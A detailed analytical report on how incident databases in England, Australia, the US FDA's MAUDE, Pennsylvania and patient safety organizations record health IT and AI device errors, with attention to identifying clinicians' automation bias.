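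The most recent national analysis draws on investigations instead of incident reports. In 2025 HSIB's successor, HSSIB, screened the summaries of 112 investigation reports published since 2018 and included 63 that involved electronic patient records. Staff repeatedly lacked information they needed, either because the system did not make it available or because they could not find it. HSSIB also found that risks had persisted despite earlier national recommendations, and that staff had few ways to raise concerns about the software. HSSIB and HSIB chose which problems to investigate, so 63 out of 112 is weak evidence of how often records contribute to harm.

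In one case, a hospital unit failed to send some discharge summaries for about a year, and the problem went unnoticed until a GP got in touch. The hospital then found several near misses and one case of harm. Staff might have assumed that the system had sent the summaries, but HSSIB reports that the sign-off process was unclear to them, so lack of knowledge is at least as good an explanation.

Hospitals' own records contain more serious harm than readers might expect from the national programme study. UKAuthority's *Hospitals acknowledge risk to patients from IT problems* covers a BBC freedom of information request to English hospital trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. Of the 116 trusts that replied, 31 reported a total of 126 instances of serious harm linked to IT, and two reported three deaths related to patient record systems. These numbers depend on which trusts keep such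 records and how they decide whether IT was to blame.

Staff in Australian public health care report about 500,000 incidents a year, over 2,000 of them with serious outcomes, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2021). If health IT still accounted for the same share as in the first state study, nearly 1,200 reports a year would involve it. Hospitals now use far more software than in 2005, so the true number is probably higher. A review described in the Commission's *HIT-related patient safety incidents* concluded that no single method could detect, investigate and classify all health IT incidents. It recommended teams with clinical, informatics and system safety skills.

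Australian states hold much of the detailed material. Queensland has released reports of drug errors linked to its electronic record in response to a right-to-information request. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Service's *Report into Queensland hospital records system* notes that hospital staff reported these data themselves. *Using human centred design and human factors* (Awad, Begg and colleagues, 2025) describes a statewide response in which staff visited sites to see how a reported software problem differed between them and to get feedback on possible redesigns. Such visits can show what a user could see on the screen. Step 3 requires this information, but short narratives often omit it.

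South Australia's electronic record system miscalculated the due dates of more than 1,700 pregnant women, which may have led to early inductions of labor, according to RealKM (2024). Judging the clinicians' decisions would require checking each woman's notes for a scan or an earlier estimate that contradicted the computer's date. An incident database might contain one report of this fault, hundreds, or none if each induction looked routine.

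## Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration on software and AI devices

Most reports in MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's database, come from device manufacturers rather than care providers, and federal rules determine which events manufacturers must report. As a result, MAUDE has much more information about device malfunctions than about errors people made by trusting a working device.

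### Who must report, and when

FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* describes a regulation that binds manufacturers, importers, and health care facilities. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Boris Babic and colleagues, explains that manufacturers must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if they have to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. User error counts as a possible cause, so if a doctor trusts a wrong result and a patient is seriously injured, the manufacturer must report the event even if it blames the doctor.

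When no serious injury occurs, a malfunction is still reportable if it could be dangerous next time, but a clinician's overreliance on a device that is working as designed usually is not. The rules therefore exclude many events relevant to automation bias, especially omission errors in which the software gave no alert, as designed.

Many reports also arrive late. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* cites an analysis of 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022, of which 71% met the 30-day deadline. About two-thirds concerned malfunctions.

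In March 2026, the FDA announced that its new Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace MAUDE in May. Anyone who repeats an old MAUDE search in the new system should first check that the search returns the same reports for the same dates.

### Software outside the device rules

Manufacturers have no duty to report problems with software that is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the device definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the line falls. FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026 and replaced it on January 29. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the later version, software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

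1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

FDA's examples of exempt software include order sets, drug interaction and allergy warnings, duplicate order alerts and reminders. Many of the events in hospital databases involve these functions. If the software met all four exemption criteria, its manufacturer would not have to tell FDA about a missing allergy warning like the one in the Pennsylvania ampicillin case. MAUDE is therefore a poor source for finding omission errors involving drug alerts.

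The January revision widened the gap slightly. FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program could now recommend one specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but it would remain under FDA oversight if it also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the revision as a softer stance within the same overall approach. FDA still treats decision support software for patients as a device.

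The guidance defines automation bias much as researchers do, including both commission and omission errors. The FDA reasons that the bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. For example, software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack could be exempt, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours could not.

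But the fourth criterion concerns the developer's intent. A busy doctor can accept the antibiotic recommendation without opening the explanation, and if the recommendation is wrong, the developer has no duty to report the event. The exemption therefore removes one of the main ways to test the assumption behind it, that clinicians will not rely primarily on the software.

### Health IT in MAUDE

Magrabi and colleagues searched 899,768 MAUDE reports for their 2012 study, *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety*. Only about 0.1% concerned health IT. The researchers analyzed 436 events involving 712 problems, of which 96% were technical and the other 28 or so were use problems. Almost half of the events were hazards, and 46 (11%) involved harm to a patient. The researchers linked four deaths to health IT.

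Under an earlier version of the same classification, 45% of problems in the Australian state database were use problems, compared with 4% in MAUDE. The gap is more plausibly due to reporting than to clinicians' skill with software, since staff filed the Australian reports about whatever disrupted their work, while MAUDE depends on manufacturers and on rules written around malfunctions. *Toward safer health care* (Kang, Wang and Yao, 2018) also found hardware and software problems and poor interface design among the frequent factors in MAUDE's health IT events.

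Reports about software sold as a device in its own right are rarer still. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 such reports among 5.1 million from 2015 to 2019. The count used product codes for such software, so it left out programs built into scanners, pumps and other hardware.

### 266 events with machine learning devices

In 2023 researchers at Macquarie University published the first systematic analysis of safety events with machine learning devices in real use. They compiled a list of 508 devices from earlier catalogs and searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021. Because none of the catalogs was authoritative, they then checked each device's approval documents and marketing material for evidence that it used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices.

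One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the events (69%). Manufacturers submitted 241 of the reports, health care facilities 11, and consumers, clinicians and other voluntary reporters 14.

Two researchers coded each event independently and then agreed on a single category. They used the Magrabi classification and added algorithm errors, errors in carrying out a task with the device, and contraindicated use (use for a purpose or patient the device is not meant for).

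| Where the problem arose | Type | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Technical | 218 | Scan stops midway; image contains artifacts |
| Processing | Technical | 28 | Wrong measurement; heart rhythm not classified |
| Output | Technical | 1 | Device freezes while displaying images |
| User's input | Use | 11 | Wrong settings; patient wrongly positioned |
| Purpose of use | Use | 7 | Heart rhythm monitor used to rule out a heart attack |

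The published categories add up to 265, one short of the total.

Although 82% of events involved data acquisition, the data contained errors in only 15 of these. In the other 203, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as broken parts, overheating or a scanner arm that moved by itself. These faults could happen to any mammography machine, with or without machine learning. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 events, or 9%.

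The outcomes were 175 hazards, 43 cases of harm, 11 near misses and 5 complaints. The other 32 events were either harmless failures or disruptions to care, but the abstract and the results section reverse the counts for these two categories, so neither count is reliable without checking the data. Of the 43 harmed patients, 23 had received extra X-rays, usually because a scan had to be repeated.

### The relative risk of use problems

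The study's most quotable result is that use problems were four times as likely to harm as technical problems. Harm occurred in 10 of the 18 events with use problems and 33 of the 248 with technical problems:

relative risk = (10 / 18) / (33 / 248) = 0.556 / 0.133 ≈ 4.2

The 95% confidence interval is 2.5 to 7. The researchers considered their result consistent with the study of England's national programme, which also reported a factor of four. The direction is the same, but the English figure is an odds ratio and the American figure is not. The odds ratio for the American data would be (10 / 8) / (33 / 215), or about 8.1.

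Use problems appear more likely than technical problems to involve harm even without the mammography machine's 184 events. The published list of harms includes 26 mammography cases, and only one looks like a use problem, in which a biopsy marker was misplaced because of wrongly entered data. If that was the machine's only use problem, the remaining events include harm in 9 of 17 use problems and 8 of 65 technical problems, a rate 4.3 times as high for use problems.

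The small number of use problems is a bigger weakness. If the coders had classified three of the ten harmful use problems as technical, the ratio would have fallen to 3.3. A different classification is quite possible, because the coders relied largely on the cause given by the reporter, usually the manufacturer.

The reporting threshold could account for the entire difference in harm rates. Manufacturers must report some harmless malfunctions but have little reason to report harmless use errors, so the 18 use problems probably include far too few harmless ones. If 57 more harmless use problems had been reported, harm would have occurred in 10 of 75, or 13%, the same as for technical problems. That is about eight more reports a year across all the devices in the study. The ratio of 4.2 may describe the reports accurately, but it is weak evidence that use problems are more dangerous in practice.

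### The ECG, insulin and coronary flow cases

The study also summarizes a few narratives in enough detail to try the four-step reading test on them.

Five reports concern a consumer device that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and checks it for abnormal rhythms. Each user received the result "normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack. The result may well have been correct, because a blocked coronary artery can deprive the heart muscle of blood while the heart still beats regularly. The manufacturer pointed out that its labeling includes a warning that the device does not detect heart attacks.

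One user with a completely blocked artery reported delaying emergency care because the device had found nothing wrong. Another checked the device two minutes before calling an ambulance and called even though it had found nothing wrong. Of the other three users, one also sought care without delay, one may have delayed, and the last user's report does not show whether they delayed.

| Person and decision | Step 1: wrong output or missing warning | Step 2: acted accordingly | Step 3: other information available | Step 4: reliance fits best | Grade |
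|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG user who delayed care | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stated, if step 1 is met |
| ECG user who called an ambulance | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Not automation bias |
| User who gave insulin without the carbohydrate | No | Only in part | Yes | No | Not automation bias |
| Staff who followed the insulin software's rates | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Open | Cannot tell |
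| Clinicians who received the coronary flow result | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Open | Cannot tell |

Read strictly, the case of the user who delayed care fails step 1, because the device reported the rhythm correctly and was never supposed to warn of a heart attack. But it is the clearest account of reliance in the study, and few MAUDE reports are likely to explain a decision so directly. Coders should probably record such cases as a separate group, "accurate output, misunderstood", and publish the count with and without them. They should not count every report coded as contraindicated use, because that code also covers the person who called the ambulance and one who complained that the packaging should have warned people with pacemakers more clearly.

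In the first insulin case, dosing software recommended insulin together with carbohydrate. The user gave only the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. The advice appears to have been sound, and the harm came from following only half of it. The user relied on the software too little rather than too much, unless they thought the insulin dose was safe by itself.

In a second, more serious insulin report, an anonymous reporter claimed that dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar twice as fast as at other hospitals, and that "several unfortunate outcomes" had followed, including a death. The report gave no details about individual patients, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. Staff who followed the software's rates for one patient after another may have shown automation bias, but a coder would need at least one patient's glucose readings and doses to judge.

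The coronary case involved software that estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. A value near 1 is normal, and doctors usually treat 0.80 or less as significant. The software gave 0.83 and 0.92 for two arteries in a patient who had just had a heart attack involving both. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 for the first artery and 0.74 for the second, and the patient had an emergency procedure to open the blockage. The first result was clearly misleading, and the heart attack was a reason to doubt it. But the report does not mention whether anyone acted on the result, so the case does not get past step 2.

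Babic and colleagues describe a similar report from January 2019 about an analysis by the company HeartFlow. A patient with a negative result later had serious chest pain and needed urgent cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow traced the error to one of the people involved in the analysis, not to its software. The source of the error matters for fixing the problem but not for step 1, because the doctor received a wrong result either way.

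### Counting reports on AI devices

Later studies have found more reports, but their totals differ widely because each defines and searches for AI devices in its own way.

| Source | Devices covered | Reports or events |
|---|---|---|
| Macquarie University researchers | 25 with confirmed machine learning | 266 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 on FDA's list | 489 |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 cleared devices | 943 |
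| Reuters | 1,357 on FDA's list | At least 1,401 |

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, all involving 36 of the 691 devices. The other 655 may also have been involved in events, because Lin and colleagues matched reports to devices by identification codes, such as approval numbers, and the Macquarie researchers had found that few MAUDE reports could be linked to an approval number.

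Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but their table, which is by product code, gives only 82% for the four largest codes. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. Glucose meters make up more than a quarter of the 943, but the Macquarie researchers had excluded them from their smaller dataset because they found no evidence that the meters used machine learning.

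Some of the glucose meter reports, such as one about an expired cartridge of test strips, were unrelated to software. Both deaths in the dataset involved the same product, and neither family member who called the company blamed the meter.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues judged 108 of 429 reports (25.2%) to be possibly related to AI and could not decide on another 148 (34.5%). The true share could therefore be as high as 60%, or well below 25% if many of the "possible" cases were unrelated.

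Missing information makes such judgments harder. In Babic and colleagues' data, the location of the event was missing from every report, the date from 32% (compared with 22% for all devices) and the reporter's occupation from 30% (compared with 13%). An analyst often can't tell whether the person who trusted the output was a physician or a patient.

Errors are harder to identify when a device outputs a probability. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be accurate, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that the error becomes visible only across many patients, for example if the device gives 80% to each of 100 people and only 30 have the disease. An analyst therefore can't complete step 1 of the reading test from a single report of this kind without data on how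 the device performs in a group, which MAUDE does not collect.

Only two reports in the dataset concerned the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely. In both, the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, though neither patient came to severe harm. Staff who stop checking on patients because they expect an alert risk an omission error, so these two reports are more useful for studying automation bias than hundreds about test strips.

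### Reports on AI-guided sinus surgery

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reprints a February 2026 Reuters investigation of AI in medical devices. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before Acclarent added machine learning to the system in 2021. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025, most of them after the system had allegedly shown the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain.

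Reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year. Wider use of the system, a greater readiness to report problems after the injuries, and duplicate reports could each explain some of the increase. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says no credible evidence connects the device or its AI to any injury.

It is also uncertain whether the AI produced the misleading information. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most reported injuries involved the displayed position of an instrument, which could come from a different part of the system. Both stroke patients have sued and allege that the AI contributed.

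Automation bias could easily occur in these operations, because the surgeon works close to structures that may be out of sight. In one of the stroke cases, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed no sign that the surgeon knew the carotid artery was near. If this is right, the surgeon probably trusted the screen. But step 3 also requires that something, such as the camera image or a known landmark, could have revealed the error. The published accounts don't establish whether anything could have, so the grade is "cannot tell".

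Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one event, and that some of the other reports resulted from data display problems. In either case, a doctor who took the lack of an alert as proof of a normal rhythm would have made an omission error. None of the 16 reports mentions an injury.

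Reuters counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include some AI errors, since a user who sees a wrong measurement cannot tell which component produced it.

### Recalls

Recalls offer a partial check on the reports, because a manufacturer that recalls a device has accepted that something needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices, and three-quarters of those recalls were for software problems. Manufacturers had recalled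 39% of the devices with adverse event reports, compared with 4% of the others.

The most recent study does not clearly point toward automation bias, although it appears to at first. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported "usage" problem (39%) and 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other characteristics, usage problems were associated with a 3.3-fold higher rate of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with no association.

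Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but their data do not fully support this. The analysis recorded whether a usage problem had ever been reported for a device, apparently without requiring the report to come before the recall. The European notices also announce corrective actions, so a recalled device is likely to have a notice simply because it was recalled. And the "usage" code covers any failure to use a device as its manufacturer expected, which could include using an expired test strip as well as misplaced trust in the result.

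The description of the fault is the most useful part of a recall for an analyst of automation bias. Lin and colleagues list one recall of software that could bring up a different patient's images when a user compared scans, and another of a product that displayed the wrong default reference ranges. An analyst can use a notice like this to establish step 1 without relying on anyone's narrative. The analyst can then search hospital reports from the affected period for clinicians who used the product, and look for signs that they accepted what it displayed.

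## Electronic health record events in Pennsylvania and ECRI reports

Most hospital record and order entry software falls outside the FDA's device reporting rules, so the most useful American data on its safety come from hospitals. Pennsylvania requires its hospitals to report safety events to the state. Elsewhere, many hospitals send confidential reports to a patient safety organization (PSO), which analyzes them under legal protection.

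### Pennsylvania's reporting duty

Pennsylvania is the only state that requires acute care facilities to report every event that harmed a patient or could have, according to the Patient Safety Authority's *Annual report*. The Authority is the state agency whose analysts study the reports in PA-PSRS. Facilities submitted 326,672 reports in 2025, and 96% of them described incidents in the legal sense shown in the table below (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). The table combines definitions from *40 Pa. Stat. § 1303.302* with the reporting rules in FindLaw's copy of the statute and in Health Information & the Law's *Medical facility reports and notifications*.

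| Category | What it covers | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious event | An event in clinical care that kills a patient or causes an unanticipated injury needing extra care | The Authority and the Department of Health, within 24 hours |
| Incident | An event in clinical care that could have injured a patient but did not | The Authority |
| Infrastructure failure | A problem with the facility's infrastructure, or a major disruption of a service, that could seriously compromise patient safety | The Department of Health, within 24 hours |

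Computer and network outages often go in the last category, out of the analysts' sight, although by definition they could seriously compromise patient safety.

A complete outage rarely causes automation bias because users have no output to trust, but a partial failure is more likely to. A Pennsylvania hospital could report an event like the unnoticed monitoring failure in the Swedish heart unit only to the Department of Health, in which case an analyst searching PA-PSRS would not find it.

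The Authority and the Department issued new guidance on the three categories in April 2026, according to *2026 Final Updated Guidance for Acute Healthcare Facility Determinations of Reporting Requirements* (2026), a notice from the state medical society, PAMED. Hospitals may have started to file outages differently since then, which would affect comparisons of reports from before and after that date.

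### The 2012 results

Of the 3,099 EHR reports that Sparnon and Marella analyzed, facilities had classed 2,763 (89%) as "event, no harm" and 320 (10%) as unsafe conditions. Fifteen reports described temporary harm, and one described significant harm.

The "no harm" group includes both errors that someone caught before they reached the patient and errors that reached the patient and required monitoring. Someone noticed the first kind, by checking the computer's output or in some other way, but perhaps nobody noticed the second kind in time. An analyst studying reliance on the computer therefore needs the original harm scores, which separate the two.

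Medication errors made up 81% of the reports, but the retrieval method inflated that share. They included 936 overdoses and 79 underdoses. A more likely explanation for this gap is that staff notice and report overdoses more readily than underdoses, rather than that software produces overdoses twelve times as often.

The most common code was wrong input (1,867 reports), followed by failure to update data (762). Technical problems accounted for about 24% of the codes, compared with 96% in the FDA study by Magrabi and colleagues. Sparnon and Marella attribute the difference partly to the reporters being front-line staff, who know when they have typed the wrong thing but seldom have enough information to suspect a faulty interface. Staff may describe any such fault as the computer being "down".

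The published totals differ slightly. The text gives 3,946 problems, the counts for individual codes add up to 3,921, and the table of codes per report implies 4,020. Some of the printed percentages use the number of reports as the denominator and others use the number of problems, so it is safer to recalculate them from the counts.

### Default values

Sparnon and Marella describe two kinds of default error: users left prefilled values unchanged (70 reports), or the system overwrote what users had entered (221). A user who left a wrong default in place may have accepted it as the system's suggestion, which would be a commission error, a form of automation bias. When the system replaced a correct entry, the user who made the entry did not accept a suggestion, but a nurse who later followed the altered order may have done so.

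The unchanged defaults are hard to find because the analysts coded them as "failure to update data", which also covers failures to transcribe orders, enter laboratory results and document care. The 70 reports make up less than a tenth of the reports with that code.

Sparnon later led a study of defaults alone. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, selected the 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed that 324 concerned EHR defaults. Of these, about 200 involved wrong times and 71 involved wrong doses.

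The later study found the opposite pattern, with 128 reports in which someone had failed to change a default and only 19 in which the system had overwritten a user's entry. In another 16, the system had filled in fields that the user left blank. Nearly half of the 324 reports did not indicate where the wrong value came from. The two studies cover nearly the same years and probably many of the same reports, so the reversal likely reflects how analysts read and coded the narratives. The 221 reports from 2012 are therefore weak evidence that overwriting is the more common problem.

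Four of the 324 events harmed a patient, and two of those patients needed hospital care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients*. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors* describes one harmful case, in which a patient received a default dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than intended. If the prescriber knew the intended dose, the case meets the first three steps of the reading test. The short description does not show whether the prescriber trusted the default or overlooked it.

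### Counting the codes nearest to automation bias

Four codes in the 2012 study describe someone who missed or misunderstood information: "not alerted" (27), "didn't look" (26), "did not look at complete record" (29) and "misread or misinterpreted" (10). Together they account for 92 of the 3,946 problems, or 2.3%. This figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of problems that involved automation bias.

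The codes do not record why someone missed the information, so the true number of automation bias cases could be far lower than 92 if most of them involved no reliance on the system.

It could also be much higher, partly because the classifier missed many relevant reports. The random sample, which analysts read in full, had 36 of these codes in 1,567 keyword hits. At the same rate, all 8,003 hits would have had about 184, twice the number found.

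Reports filed under other codes can also involve automation bias. In one Pennsylvania case, a physician wanted a patient to have four doses of magnesium oxide but typed the limit into a free-text box instead of entering a stop date. The pharmacist who verified the order and the nurses who gave the drug did not act on the note, and the patient received six doses. Sparnon and Marella present this as an example of data entered in the wrong field, which describes the physician's error. The pharmacist's and nurses' decisions are "consistent with" automation bias because they followed an order that lacked a stop date while the correct instruction was in the same system.

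Wrong input is the largest code, with 1,867 reports, and could include the most uncounted cases. In some of these reports, someone entered a wrong weight and the system calculated a wrong dose from it. The code records the typing error but not whether a second person accepted the dose despite having a reason to doubt it. If a second person did so in one in ten wrong-input reports, that would add 187 cases, about twice the original 92.

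### Medication errors in 2016

In April 2015 the Authority added a question to the reporting form: "Did Health IT cause or contribute to this event?" *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology* (Lawes and Grissinger, 2017) analyzed the 889 medication errors from the first half of 2016 that reporters had attributed to health IT. The 2012 search had found only 3,099 reports of all kinds in eight years. Hospitals had more software by 2016, but the new question must also have increased the number of reports.

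Of the 889 errors, 615 (69%) reached the patient and eight caused harm. Order entry systems were involved in half of them.

In 26 reports, the writer mentioned that no alert had appeared. Lawes and Grissinger take this as a sign that health professionals depend on alerts, but some writers may have been explaining afterward how the error got through, without having expected an alert at the time. In one case, a patient received acetaminophen by mouth about an hour after an intravenous dose, and the reporter noted that the computer had given no warning. The earlier dose was probably on the medication record, so the case is "consistent with" an omission error. In four reports, from three hospitals, the writer mentioned that the health system had turned off alerts for prescribers. Coders would have to decide whether an alert that the health system deliberately disabled still counts as one that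 should have appeared.

Alerts did appear in 21 other reports, but only three of the 26 alerts changed what the clinician did. Staff have little reason to report an error that an alert prevented, so the failure rate of nearly 90% in these reports can't be generalized to all alerts.

In one of these reports, a physician trusted one part of a system and dismissed another. The patient's home medication list wrongly recorded 810 aspirin tablets a day. The physician reordered aspirin from the list, which produced an order for 65,610 mg, and overrode the maximum dose warnings. When the pharmacist questioned the order, the physician corrected it to 81 mg and explained that they had reordered the medication as entered. Overriding the warnings was the opposite of automation bias. Reordering from the list meets all four steps of the test, and the physician's explanation supports a grade of "stated",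 although the physician may never have read the dose.

Lawes and Grissinger also mention practitioners who did not give a drug because the electronic medication administration record had not prompted them that it was due. These cases closely fit the definition of an omission error, but Lawes and Grissinger do not count them. They do count 39 reports in which a prescriber typed instructions into a comments field and a pharmacist or nurse overlooked them, usually following the main order instead. Those 39 reports are at least as promising a source of automation bias cases as the 26 reports about missing alerts.

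A wrong weight was the most common cause of overdoses. In one report, a patient who weighed 46 kg received a dose of enoxaparin based on a recorded weight of 148 kg. Whoever gave the injection presumably saw the patient and so had reason to question the weight. The report attributes the overdose to the weight entry and does not describe the decision to give the dose.

### The study of 1,508 medication errors

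Adams, Pruitt and colleagues used a larger collection of reports in *Identifying Health Information Technology Usability Issues Contributing to Medication Errors*, drawn from more than 595 facilities between January 2013 and September 2018. After a computer search, reviewers read 2,700 reports and found 1,508 that described a medication error associated with health IT. About half of these errors (750) reached the patient. A later review, *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles*, wrongly gives 750 as the number that caused harm.

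The reviewers found a usability issue in 97% of the 1,508 reports. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of devices, drugs and care processes, lists the most common types as data entry (43%), workflow support (30%), alerting (16%), and system automation and defaults (6%).

The 97% depends heavily on how readily reviewers infer a design problem from a short narrative. *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (2018), by several of the same researchers, used a stricter standard that required explicit language linking usability to possible harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study links EHR usability issues to patient harm*, 1,956 of 1.735 million reports named an EHR supplier or product as a possible contributor to harm, and 557 of those (28%) met the usability standard. Neither percentage measures the share of errors that bad design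 causes.

The alerting and defaults categories are the closest to automation bias and would contain about 240 and 90 of the 1,508 reports, respectively. The equivalent shares in the 2018 study were slightly higher, at 22% and 8%, according to the final report on the group's research, *Developing Evidence-based User Centered Design and Implementation Guidelines to Improve Health Information* (Ratwani, Hettinger and colleagues, 2021). The categories cover faults in the software and do not show whether the clinician relied on it, and the researchers could not ask the reporters.

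### ECRI's call for health IT events

In April 2012 ECRI Institute PSO, ECRI's patient safety organization, asked its members and those of partner PSOs to send at least ten health IT events each. The request and routine reporting over the same nine weeks produced 171 events from 36 facilities, mostly hospitals. One person classified them all with the Magrabi scheme and found 211 problems.

| Leading problem | Number | Share of the 211 |
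|---|---|---|
| Interface between systems | 33 | 16% |
| Wrong input | 30 | 14% |
| System configuration | 27 | 13% |
| Wrong record retrieved | 23 | 11% |
| Software functionality | 20 | 9% |

Computer-related problems made up 56% of ECRI's total, more than twice the technical share in Pennsylvania's data. ECRI had asked specifically for health IT events, which naturally leads people to think of software that failed. Most of Pennsylvania's reports were routine ones, in which staff describe an error and may mention the software in passing.

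The request probably also attracted more serious events. Eight of the 124 events with a harm score (6%) involved harm, compared with 0.5% of reports in Pennsylvania's 2012 data. Three of the eight may have contributed to a death.

ECRI interviewed some of the organizations where the harmful events occurred, so a few cases have more detail than usual. In one, a cancer patient had orders for two forms of morphine, an extended-release dose every 12 hours and a smaller immediate-release dose as needed. The electronic administration record cut off both entries after "morphine". When the patient complained of pain, staff gave both at once, and the patient stopped breathing and needed resuscitation. Staff acted on a misleading display, but the account has no information on whether the packaging or another screen would have shown the difference, so the case is graded "cannot tell".

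### The federal analysis of two PSOs

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT, a federal agency, commissioned a much larger analysis, *Health Information Technology Adverse Event Reporting* (Mardon, Olinger and colleagues, 2014). It examined data from ECRI and from UHC, an alliance of academic medical centers with its own PSO. Both organizations used AHRQ's Common Formats, which include a question about whether health IT was implicated in the event.

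Reporters often left blank the question of whether an event involved health IT. In ECRI's database, 96% of 312,881 events had no answer. UHC had answers for about half of its 450,000 events, and 9,726 of those (4.2%) involved health IT.

More than half of the 9,726 events (55%) were in the "other" category, and 33% involved medication. The Common Formats sort events mainly by their effect on the patient, with categories such as falls and pressure ulcers, and many software problems fit none of them. UHC's own categories show that the 5,370 "other" events included problems that a search restricted to medication errors would have missed: 1,224 with medical records or patient identification, 1,036 with care coordination or communication, and 1,036 with laboratory tests.

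The answers to the health IT question were not very reliable either. UHC's analysts read 2,260 events marked as health IT and confirmed 1,559 (69%). They also searched 500 events marked "no" for computer-related words, read the 15 that matched, and found six that involved health IT. Mardon and colleagues estimate from this that reporters had wrongly answered "no" for about 25% of the true health IT events. Because the estimate rests on only six reports, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 42% from sampling error alone. The analysts also assumed that the 485 events without matching words were unrelated to health IT, so the estimate may be too low.

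ECRI's analysts applied the Magrabi codes to 671 health IT reports from their database. The four codes most closely related to automation bias were more common in these reports than in the Pennsylvania reports.

| Code | Pennsylvania, 2012 (3,099 reports) | ECRI, 2014 (671 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Not alerted | 27 | 4 |
| Didn't look | 26 | 19 |
| Did not look at complete record | 29 | 16 |
| Misread or misinterpreted | 10 | 10 |
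| Total | 92 | 49 |
| Codes per 100 reports | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Sparnon worked on both studies, so different samples are a more likely explanation than different coding habits. ECRI's analysts read only reports that contained "order" together with "record" or "document", and they warn against drawing conclusions about patterns from those reports.

The codes in ECRI's earlier study of 171 events are not comparable with Sparnon and Marella's. ECRI put 15 reports under the code for missing data at retrieval. Sparnon and Marella used the same code number for people who did not look at the complete record, but ECRI also used it when the data were not there to see. In ECRI's example, a patient's allergies were never transferred from the outpatient system to the pharmacy system, and the pharmacist noticed they were missing and asked about them.

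UHC's analysts added their own categories, which had much higher counts. Among the 1,559 confirmed events, they recorded 199 cases of missed or overlooked information (146 of them concerning orders) and 138 cases in which staff did not review or seek out information in the record. They also found 45 cases of missing alerts or inadequate decision support, and 12 in which a user ignored or overrode an alert. These numbers can't be scaled up to the whole database because the analysts read all the imaging events but only 9% of the medication events.

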